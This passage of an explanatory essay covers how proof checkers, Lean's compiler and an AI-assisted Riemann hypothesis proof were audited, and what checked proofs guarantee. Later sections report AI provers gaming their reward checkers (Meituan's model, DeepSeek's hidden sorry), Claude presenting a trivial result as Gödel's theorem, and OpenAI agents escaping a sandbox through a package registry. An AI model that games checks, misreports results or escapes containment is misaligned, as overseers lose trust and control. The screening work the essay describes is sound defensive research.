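### Lean's own compiler

Thompson's attack is possible in principle for Lean. According to Lean's documentation, most of its compiler is written in Lean, so building it requires an earlier version. The developers keep that version as Lean-generated C files in the repository's stage0 directory and update them regularly. A self-reproducing backdoor in those files could survive every update.

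In March 2024, people discovered that a trusted contributor had planted a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program. Yury Kudryashov then asked in the chat thread *stage0* (Berman, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) whether Lean had any precautions against a similar attack. Henrik Böving replied that a bot or trusted contributors made most of the updates, but that there weren't really any measures against a trusted contributor who turned malicious.

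Breitner responded by writing a program that replayed old updates to check whether each generated version followed from the one before. There had been 1,825 updates since 2019. Some would not build, so he had to work out from old branches what the developers had actually compiled. By June 2024 he could trace the current files back to a version from November 25, 2020, in 1,088 steps. When a colleague asked whether they could trust his verification, Breitner said that anyone could copy the project, delete his results and run the audit again.

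The audit shows that nobody added a backdoor to the generated files after November 2020 without also putting it in the published source. It does not show that the 2020 version was free of backdoors or that the source changes since then were harmless. Breitner acknowledged that someone would still have to read all those changes.

Trusting Lean's compiler matters more for con-leche than for nanoda. ammkrn, the account that publishes nanoda, explains that checking a Lean proof does not normally require trusting the compiler, because the kernel checks the proof without compiling it. But con-leche is itself a Lean program, so Lean's compiler has to compile it before it can check anything. Running con-ron as well means an attacker would have to sabotage both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

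### When the compiled program disagrees with the theorem

Ordinary bugs can cause the same mismatch between source and executable. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company's article, traces it to a bug in a function that extracts part of a string. For a request for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

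Lean could therefore prove from the definition that the result was an empty string. It could also prove, by running the compiled function through native_decide, that the result was "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel had made no mistake. The native_decide shortcut adds the compiled program's result as an axiom, so anyone who checked Lean's list of the axioms behind the "proof" would have seen that it relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the disagreement between the two versions of the function within five days.

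A verified checker is more exposed to this kind of fault, because the fault doesn't show up in any list of axioms. If con-leche relied on a function whose two versions disagreed, the compiled program could accept a false proof without warning, even though con-leche's correctness theorem was true.

Memory errors can do similar damage. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), the programmer kirancodes describes testing lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on unusual inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but found one in Lean's runtime.

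To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes of memory. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then tried to read far more data into them than they could hold. A 156-byte file could trigger this. The overflowing data can overwrite other parts of the program's memory, which in a proof checker might include a formula or the verdict.

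To defend against such errors, the command `lake check --paranoid` runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, in addition to the other kernels. According to de Moura, this version stops when it detects memory corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer. It would not detect every runtime bug, since the two versions of the string function, for example, could have disagreed without corrupting any memory. De Moura also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler, which would address that problem more directly.

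### The physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof cannot guarantee what a computer will do, even if engineers have verified everything down to the machine code. We can prove that a program gives the right answer on an abstract machine because we decide how that machine behaves. But a real processor is a physical object, so our beliefs about how it behaves depend on observation and can always turn out to be wrong.

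Fetzer was right about the logic, as Pollack concedes. Pollack writes that any verified system is ultimately based on a model of the hardware, which rests on physics and experiment, so belief in a machine-checked proof depends on knowledge of the physical world. But the proof is still useful, because it limits the possible sources of a wrong answer to the hardware and the other stated assumptions.

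Fetzer's objection is also less damaging for proof checkers than for most programs. An aircraft control program has to work on one particular machine at one particular moment, but a checker can examine the same file again on other machines, as Pollack suggests. A random fault, such as a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory, would then go unnoticed only if every run gave the same wrong verdict.

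Repetition is less effective against sabotage. Thompson warned that malicious code in a processor's built-in instructions would be "almost impossible to detect". In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a malicious processor modification that one factory employee could plant by adding as little as a single logic gate. Wheeler's method is hard to apply to chips because they are harder to compare than files. He sees some hope in an X-ray technique, reported in 2019, that could reveal a chip's structure without damaging it.

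An ordinary proof also depends on something physical, the reader's brain. Pollack notes that when we read a proof, we assume that we recognize symbols consistently and that our short-term memory works. He calls it "paradoxical" that we demand more evidence about the computer partly because we know how to investigate it. He does not accept that a proof on paper offers a certainty that machines lack.

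### Where to stop

The regress of proofs about checkers could reasonably stop at a machine simple enough for people to understand without help. Pollack suggested using such a machine to check the verification of a more realistic one. Programmers have built something similar for compilers. Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes starting from a 256-byte program that people have inspected by hand and using it to build larger and larger tools, until the tools can compile a complete software environment. This removes the need to trust an existing compiler, but people must still trust the processor that runs the first 256 bytes.

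Most people who check a Lean proof do not need to go that far. They can rely on several kernels having rechecked con-leche's proof, read the theorem themselves or find someone competent who has, and run con-leche and con-ron on different machines. Further checks are worthwhile if they could fail for a new reason. After nine runs on one type of processor, a tenth adds almost nothing unless it uses a different type, which would test an assumption that the first nine shared.

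How much assurance a checker needs also depends on the harm a bad proof could do. People can remove a bad proof from a mathematical library and recheck whatever depended on it. But if engineers use one to justify connecting a control system to a power station, the system may cause damage before anyone finds the error, so it makes sense for them to pay for a checker verified down to its machine code and for hardware from more than one manufacturer.

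## How was the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines in the archive. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, it contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. No referee could read a proof that long, so people had to check the code.

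Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained how to do this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He proposed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's official kernel?

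On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its library, announced in a joint statement that Alpöge's proof passed all four tests (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Reading the statement

Buzzard's first question needs a human reader. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, he found about 38 whose code did not even state the paper's main theorem. Alpöge's first theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, and it has five parts:

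| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | Take any complex number *s* |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | Suppose that the zeta function, ζ, is zero at *s* |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | Suppose also that *s* is not a negative even number (*n* can be 0, 1, 2 and so on, which gives −2, −4, −6, …) |
| `s ≠ 1` | Suppose finally that *s* differs from 1 |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | Then *s* has real part 1/2 |

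The definition comes from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have tailored it to the proof.

A mistake that makes a statement too strong does little harm, because it usually makes the statement false and so unprovable. Without the clause about even numbers, for example, *s* = −2 would be a counterexample, since ζ(−2) = 0. The dangerous mistakes are those that make a statement too weak, by excluding zeros that mathematicians care about or by using the wrong function.

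The clause *s* ≠ 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. A Lean function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to produce about −0.977 at 1. *The Twenty Lines*, an analysis on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, recounts that Loeffler's first version lacked the clause until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the clause, the formal statement would have been trivially false if the value had been 0. The value is not 0, so the clause excludes no zeros, and Lean can prove that the statement is equivalent without it.

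Readers also need to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but they can check this without following its construction. Mathlib proves that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, apart from the choice of its value at 1.

Volunteers found another way to test the statement. Maier reports that they combined Alpöge's theorem with existing formal work to derive Robin's inequality,

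σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n) for every whole number n > 5040,

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and σ(n) is the sum of divisors, as in Lagarias's inequality. Robin's inequality is also equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A doubter can therefore read a statement about divisors instead of one about complex numbers.

Of the archive's other four theorems, one restates the Riemann hypothesis and three extend it to *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The three extensions use definitions written for the release, so they needed a fresh reading. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland shows that this restriction is necessary, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0.

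All five statements fit in about twenty lines, which is unusually short. Buzzard contrasts this with a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

### Compiling the code

Compiling the modules reveals any missing files or proofs that don't work. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all 175,187 modules without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Schiller (2026) reports in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that the same job took 52 hours on a smaller machine with 20 processor cores and produced 98 gigabytes of files.

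Lean normally sends each definition and theorem to the kernel as it compiles them, so a successful build is evidence that the proof is valid. But the build also runs any metaprograms in the archive, and a malicious one could interfere with Lean or the computer. The volunteers therefore exported the finished proof as plain data and compared their files. Dozens of people reported producing the same file, so a faulty or hacked computer could not explain the result.

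Matching files would not expose malicious code that did the same thing on every machine. One build ran in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the computer, and still produced the same export. Sutherland also compared his copies of 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official ones. They matched byte for byte, which ruled out a doctored library.

### Looking for hidden assumptions

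A Lean file can compile without proving its main theorem. The writer can put the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or simply declare the theorem to be an axiom. The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For all five of Alpöge's theorems it lists only the three axioms that mathematicians use throughout Mathlib:

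- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when we group related objects together, related objects give the same group, as 1/2 and 2/4 give the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick a member of any type that has one.

If any part of the proof had used `sorry`, the list would have included the axiom `sorryAx`. The `native_decide` shortcut would also have added an axiom.

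The list of axioms a theorem depends on can change between versions of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, although nobody changed the file. The newer version proves a routine fact differently, using `Classical.choice`. The change is harmless here, but anyone who repeats an audit should use the same version.

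The audit also assumes that the kernel has checked everything the theorem depends on. Schiller searched all the source files for words that could indicate a way around the kernel. He found no `sorry`, no `native_decide` and no use of the option that turns the kernel off, but he did find eleven places where the archive defines commands, runs code during the build or adds declarations directly. He read them all and found nothing that bypassed the kernel, though he acknowledges that a search for particular words cannot rule out every trick.

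### Matching the theorem to Mathlib's definition

Alpöge's main theorem reads `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. This line alone doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis was proved, because Lean lets programmers introduce new notation. Somewhere in its 17 million lines, the archive could have changed the meaning of `RiemannHypothesis` to "1 = 1".

The comparator tool guards against this. As Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, explains, it works with two exports. The *challenge* contains the statements with `sorry` for their proofs, and the *solution* contains the real proofs. Comparator then takes three steps:

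1. It compares each theorem's statement in the two exports, including the definitions that the statement depends on.
2. It confirms that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
3. It gives the solution to one or more proof checkers.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a short challenge file that imports only Mathlib. If the archive had replaced `riemannZeta` with a function that is never zero, the definitions in the two exports would have differed and the first step would have failed. Readers therefore need to trust only the challenge file and Mathlib, and can ignore how the archive presents its theorem.

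Comparator and a separate comparison mode in con-leche both confirmed that the statements matched. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

### Replaying the proof through the official kernel

A program called leanchecker loads the compiled modules and rechecks their contents with the official kernel, without running the archive's metaprograms. By about 18:17 UTC on November 20, it had accepted all 175,187 modules on Sutherland's machine. This ruled out that a metaprogram had added a theorem during the build without the kernel checking it.

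The official kernel was much slower on the exported file because it uses only one thread. The joint statement of November 21 lists it among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier reports that its runs had not finished by the next morning. The same kernel had already finished replaying the proof module by module, so the disagreement is about a second pass.

A bug in the kernel was a more serious concern. Alpöge's archive uses Lean 4.33.1, and Lean's developers described three more soundness bugs in the release notes for the next version, 4.34.0, so the kernel that replayed the proof may have had them. People had to use other checkers to answer Buzzard's fourth question.

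### Rechecking with other programs

The exported proof, which checkers can read without running any of the archive's code, is 61,570,595,788 bytes long, or about 62 gigabytes, and compresses to 7.7 gigabytes. Sutherland published the file with a digital fingerprint, so other people can confirm that they have the same copy and check it without compiling anything. These were his results on the first day:

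| Checker | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled modules | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, as included with Lean 4.36.0 | Export | Declined | No verdict |

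The five modules that lean4lean did not accept at first contain statements that Lean proves by running a long calculation inside the kernel. Lean4lean stopped when it reached its limit on the number of steps. After Sutherland raised the limit, it accepted all five. A higher limit does not make the checker less strict, because every extra step must follow the same rules.

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it uses a *reflexive* inductive type, which they did not support. A member of such a type can contain a function that returns members of the same type. For example, we can define a tree with infinitely many branches as a function that takes a natural number *n* and returns the *n*th smaller tree.

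A checker rejects a proof when it finds a step that breaks the rules. It declines when it reaches something it was not designed to judge, which is no evidence for or against the proof. The toy checker returns "reject" for any rule name it doesn't recognize, even if the rule is valid. Con-leche uses a separate exit code for declining, so Sutherland could tell the two results apart.

The newest con-leche supports the type and accepted the proof. In an ordinary checker, a programmer rushing to support a new feature might have introduced a bug. Con-leche's consistency theorem covers everything the checker accepts, so the proof of that theorem has to cover the new feature too. Con-ron had also accepted the export by the time of the joint statement.

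Because Nanoda accepted the proof, it is unlikely to depend on a bug found only in the official kernel. Con-leche's acceptance also protects against undiscovered bugs, if the assumptions behind Con-leche's theorem hold. The Riemann hypothesis is then true if Lean's logic is consistent, because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 statement.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks, starting from Alpöge's archive. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compilation, the axiom audit, the kernel replay and a nanoda check had finished without errors by November 21. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped test the result after helping to write the proof and writing con-leche. That would be a reason for suspicion if people had to rely on Claude's report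 of the results, but the checkers are ordinary programs, and anyone can download the export and run them without an AI system.

### The objection that a condition is always true

A critic named Nielsen found a different reason to doubt the proof. A condition in the archive that should express a geometric fact is defined as True, so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code proves only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

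Schiller traced everything that the main theorem mentions, directly or indirectly, a total of 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items. They include the trivial condition but not a more meaningful version, as Nielsen had said. Schiller found that the proof establishes the condition and passes it along, but he found no step that takes it apart to extract information. His method could miss some indirect uses.

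Even if the proof uses the condition, Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. We could add the line False → False to a valid proof in the toy logic without weakening its last line. A condition that is always true is easy to prove, but nothing useful follows from it, so if a later step needed the real geometric fact, the kernel would reject that step. The kernel also wouldn't accept a proof of "the Riemann hypothesis equals itself" as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they are different propositions.

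### The 76,000-line version

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has 794 modules and about 76,000 lines of code, or 112,827 counting comments and blank lines.

The next day, Rubinstein reported that it had passed a full comparator run with six kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and two versions of Lean's own. The run took five hours. Waterloo's computers do not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland ran the check with the sandbox and got the same result. Molnár later completed the sandboxed check in 3 hours and 47 minutes on a desktop workstation, using only eight processor cores.

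The shorter proof rewrites the original, so it is not independent evidence for the mathematical ideas. But it reduces the doubt about kernel versions, because Molnár checked it with Lean 4.35.0, which came out after the fixes for the summer's bugs, and Lean's own kernels finished checking the export.

The two proofs also use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the main definitions were the same in both but that some of the definitions they depend on had changed, and he had not formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland tested the statements with 32 small theorems, such as the one about the clause *s* ≠ 1, and all of them hold in both versions.

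Mathematicians have also begun to write the argument out for human readers. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims. It does not fully prove any of them, so readers still depend on Lean for those proofs.

The table shows what each check contributed and what a skeptic could still question:

| Check | What it established | What remained assumed |
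|---|---|---|
| Reading the statement | Mathlib's definition expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Readers understood it and the definitions beneath it |
| Compiling and comparing exports | The code is complete and gives the same result on different machines | No malicious code fooled every build in the same way |
| Axiom audit | The proof has no declared gaps or extra axioms | The kernel checked every step |
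| Statement matching | The archive proves Mathlib's statement | The export and comparison tools handle statements correctly |
| Official kernel replay | No theorem got in without a kernel check | The proof does not exploit a kernel bug |
| nanoda and lean4lean | The proof does not depend on a bug found only in the official kernel | The checkers have no shared or combined weakness that the proof exploits |
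| con-leche and con-ron | No programming error in their shared algorithm let a contradiction through | Their correctness proofs are valid, the set theory is consistent, and the compilers, runtimes and hardware work |

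## What does a checked proof guarantee about code or proofs written by AI?

Nobody had to understand how Claude found its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the checkers processed only the finished proof. Programs can be checked the same way. The supplier provides a program with a proof that it meets some requirement, and the recipient runs a small checker on the proof. The supplier can be a stranger, a buggy compiler or an AI system. If the checker is correct and accepts the proof, the program meets the requirement as written.

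### Proof-carrying code

George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s under the name *proof-carrying code*. In 1996 he and Peter Lee applied it to small programs that users wanted to run inside an operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the machine or expose its data. The user has to find a proof that the program is safe, and the operating system only has to check it, which is much easier.

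*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a modern version for Linux. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of Linux for jobs such as filtering network traffic. Linux first analyzes each program and rejects it unless the analysis shows it is safe. The analysis is crude, so it also rejects many safe programs.

For example, suppose a program has an 800-byte buffer. It writes *u* bytes at the start, where *u* is between 0 and 800, and then writes at most 800 − *u* bytes from position *u* onward. The second write can never go past byte *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But Linux tracks the range of each quantity separately. The starting position and the length can each be as high as 800, so Linux calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

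Researchers have extended Linux so that users can supply the missing argument. Linux generates a formula describing the danger, roughly "the program gets this far and the write goes past byte 800". An ordinary program outside the core of Linux then searches for a proof that the formula is contradictory. In this example the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and its central step cancels *u* against −*u*. If the proof passes Linux's checker, Linux no longer treats that write as a danger.

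The security of the machine now depends on the checker. One of these projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework, used a checker with about 5,000 lines of unverified C, in which Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs. The checker accepted some steps without checking them. It also had a rule that is correct for ordinary integers but not for the fixed-size numbers that processors use. If *a* is positive, the rule lets a proof infer *y* < *x* from *y* × *a* < *x* × *a*. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, so the rule gives 64 < 0. Cai and colleagues turned this into a 13-step proof of False, which the checker accepted as a refutation of any formula.

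They first wrote their replacement, Keel, as a function in Lean and proved that the function accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory. Then they wrote a C version and proved that it agrees with the Lean function, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory proportional to the size of its input. On 1,588 files of real eBPF programs, Linux reached the same verdicts with Keel as with the old checker, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall.

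Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write Keel's C code and its Lean proofs, one of which is 52,398 lines long. Cai and colleagues do not rely on these AI tools to be right, because Lean checks the proofs. In the same way, Linux does not have to trust whoever supplies a proof about an eBPF program, because Keel checks it.

Keel's guarantee still depends on the C compiler, the program that prints the C code, and the formal descriptions of arithmetic, C and the Linux functions that Keel calls. It also depends on the part of Linux that writes the formula to be proved. If that part wrote the wrong formula, Keel would correctly check a proof of something irrelevant.

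### When the specification is too weak

In *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, Coquand (2026) describes asking Claude to prove Gödel's theorem in the proof assistant Agda. Claude was to work alone from a published paper, but one of the theorems in that paper was false. After several days Claude had failed to prove it, but announced that it had found another route to Gödel's result. Coquand was impressed until he realized that the statement Claude had proved had very little to do with Gödel's.

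He then switched to lecture notes from 1963, where a subtler problem appeared. The notes define a function L that lists the code numbers of a theory's theorems as L(0), L(1), L(2) and so on. The theory's consistency is then the statement that L(*x*) is never the code of False, and Gödel's theorem becomes "if the theory proves this statement, it also proves False". The notes specify that every theorem appears in the list, but not that *only* theorems do.

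This omission makes the result trivial. Suppose L lists every formula, including False at position 7. The theory can prove that L(7) is the code of False. If it also proved that L(*x*) is never the code of False, it would contradict itself and so prove False. The required statement is therefore true, but the argument is unrelated to Gödel's because L lists all formulas, not just those the theory can prove. Claude presented a proof of this kind as a very simple proof of the second incompleteness theorem.

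Agda correctly accepted it because every step was valid. Coquand concluded that language models can reason correctly from an incorrect specification without detecting that it no longer matches the intended idea. In the final version, L returns the code of 0 = 0 whenever its input is not a genuine proof, which closes the gap. That version has about 50,000 lines of Agda, none of which Coquand wrote. He caught both errors because he knew the correct statement of Gödel's theorem, but people often won't have that knowledge when an AI system gives them a new result.

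Specifications of software have gaps too. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, the compression program in which testing exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime. According to kirancodes, one of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the project needed further theorems about the compression format.

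None of the theorems covered the module that reads ZIP archives. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the data that follows, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the file's size. During the tests, the header of a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes, and lean-zip crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program handles such files without trouble. The crash did not contradict any theorem, but the runtime bug undermined an assumption behind all of them.

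The proofs were still worth having, since the tests found no memory errors in the verified code. kirancodes compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

More careful human review helps, but reviewers miss things. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 software projects. The agents must write the code and prove that it meets a total of 2,705 specifications. People reviewed every specification, but an agent can also submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that the reference code violates it. During the test's preparation, these proofs exposed several errors that the reviewers had missed. The best agent fully solved 27 of the 43 projects.

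This safeguard works only for specifications that require too much, because an agent can easily satisfy one that requires too little. Ye and colleagues observed that agents sometimes avoid an algorithm that is hard to verify by writing a simpler one that satisfies the same specifications. If the programmers chose the original algorithm for its speed, and the specification doesn't cover speed, the proof will still succeed and users will get a slower program. To find weaknesses like this, reviewers can try to derive expected consequences from the specification, as volunteers did when they derived Robin's inequality from Alpöge's theorem.

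### Do AI provers exploit flaws in checkers?

Claude's mistakes with Gödel's theorem look like misunderstandings, but reinforcement learning could also teach a model to cheat, as Max feared. In March 2026 de Moura said that systems in training sometimes try to exploit flaws in checkers. By December, Breitner had still not seen a system try to exploit Lean unprompted. The published measurements are largely consistent with both statements, because the tricks they record exploit the software around Lean's kernel, not the kernel itself.

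The clearest case comes from the Chinese company Meituan. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes how its model's success rate shot up around the 80th step of training. The scoring program checked that Lean could compile the file and that the target theorem's text had not changed, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem. A new definition placed above a theorem can change its meaning without changing a word of it. The researchers wrote a program that looks for such cheats, added it to the scoring, and resumed training from step 80. They then compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

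| Test (each includes the ones above it) | Old scoring, step 100 | Repaired scoring, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 1,003 | 715 |
| The theorem's text is unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file contains no known cheat | 286 | 499 |

About 71% of the first model's apparent successes contained a cheat. It also solved fewer problems without cheating than the second model did, presumably because cheating was an easier way to earn the reward than learning to prove theorems. The second model did better, but 203 of the 702 proofs that would have passed the old scoring failed the new test.

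Another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, learned to exploit a bug in Lean itself, its developers reported in 2025. Lean's `apply?` tactic searches the library for theorems that might help with the current step and fills the gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 a proof could use this tactic in a way that suppressed the warning.

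Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often this happens. They gave the model 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms it depended on, which exposes a hidden `sorry`. With 32 independent attempts per problem, 4 of the model's 13 solutions were fake. With 128 attempts, 8 of 18 were. They also tried a tree search, which concentrates the attempts on approaches that have done well so far. With 32 attempts, 11 of its 27 solutions were fake, and with 128, 19 of 44 were.

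The search roughly doubled the number of fakes, but it also found more real solutions, so the share of fakes at 128 attempts was almost the same with and without it. The same audit found no fakes from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover. Cheating rates therefore depend heavily on the model and how its developers trained it, so no single rate applies to all AI provers.

Breitner's observation was about the kernel and the external checkers. If we read it more broadly, the DeepSeek case is an exception, since nobody asked the model to look for a bug in Lean. But the `apply?` bug was in the layer above the kernel, and an ordinary axiom audit catches it. Finding a new kernel bug is much harder, and in the known cases people either set out to find one or did not explain how the model came across it.

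### How developers screen proofs

Most developers now screen AI-written proofs with some version of the checks that volunteers used for the Riemann hypothesis. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents sometimes try to cheat the test software even when a proof assistant checks their work. Besides the usual checks, its screening program forbids new imports because they can hide redefinitions.

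*LLM2Cert* (2026) stores a digital fingerprint of the theorem and rejects any proof that changes the theorem. *h1* (2026) rechecks the statement each time the model revises its proof, then replays the final version through the kernel. In *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026), the screening program rejected all 58 candidate proofs that contained `sorry` or a similar device and all 65 that used `native_decide`. These figures don't measure cheating, because a model may use `sorry` simply as a placeholder.

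Strict checking is slow, which matters when each training step produces thousands of proofs. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) compares three checkers on 1,000 requests from a service run by the company Axiom Math. The median time was 0.97 seconds for the AXLE checker, 10.1 seconds for SafeVerify and 95.7 seconds for comparator. AXLE saves time by assuming that every theorem in the file reached Lean's kernel in the normal way, so it could accept an unchecked theorem inserted by a metaprogram.

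In the comparison, AXLE never accepted a proof that either of the other tools rejected for a genuine flaw. This offers limited reassurance, because nearly all of the 1,000 proofs were bad ones that AXLE also rejected. Of the proofs on which comparator reached a verdict, AXLE accepted only 58. If 1 in 20 of the proofs that AXLE accepts were fake, a sample of 58 would still contain no fakes about 5% of the time. The requests also came from ordinary use of the service, while a model in training can make millions of attempts and earns a reward for any trick that works.

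*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends using the strictest possible checks for the reward. Where that is too slow, developers could run a fast checker on every proof and comparator on a random sample. Sampling would almost immediately catch a trick as common as the ones Meituan's model used. If 71% of accepted proofs are fake, the chance that ten random ones are all genuine is about four in a million. Sampling would be much less likely to catch a trick the model rarely used.

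### Why failed attacks do not prove safety

A program can screen proofs because a proof is a finite object that it can examine. Kang and Kim argue that this is the main difference between using AI for mathematics and using it for security. A single proof establishes the Σ1 statement "this theorem has a proof", but no single example can establish the Π1 statement "this program has no exploit".

They illustrate this with two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by AI. In both cases, they say, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical test kept the ones that succeeded, which were break-ins in July and proofs of theorems in October. When a model fails to find a proof, mathematicians lose only some computing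 time, but when testers fail to find an exploit, people may start relying on an unsafe system.

Kang and Kim prove that surviving an AI's attacks does not, in general, show that a program is safe, however good the AI is. Suppose a testing system tries a limited number of attacks on each program and reports "safe" if they all fail. Then it wrongly reports "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, we could list them in a table and have the system check the table first. It would then give the right answer for every program, and we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument works no matter how the system chooses its attacks.

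This theorem has limited practical force because it does not show how often the testing system is wrong about the programs people use. The infinitely many mistakes might all involve contrived programs that nobody would write. A better attacker still finds more real bugs, but its failure to find any in a program does not prove that there are none.

Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, usually with an *invariant*. This is a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Suppose a program stores a number that starts at 0, and each input either adds 2 to it or doubles it. The number can never become 7, because it starts even and both operations keep it even. This argument covers infinitely many sequences of inputs without testing any of them.

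A checker can verify a proof that a program is safe, just as it can verify the proof of a theorem. "This program has a safety proof" is therefore a Σ1 statement, and an AI system can search for the proof as it would in mathematics. Progress in AI mathematics should make verified software cheaper, although any given logic lacks safety proofs for some safe programs.

A program run in a sandbox no longer has to be safe, but the sandbox then needs a proof that it blocks every way out. In July, agents got out of OpenAI's sandbox through a registry that supplied them with software packages and had limited access to the internet.

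According to Kang and Kim, relying on a checked proof of safety still requires that the checker is sound, the logic is consistent, the definitions express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the system people actually run. Mathematicians also depend on the first three conditions, but the fourth applies only when a theorem is about something in the world. OpenAI's testers had treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Even a flawless proof based on the testers' understanding of the registry would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

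### Could we prove that an AI system is safe?

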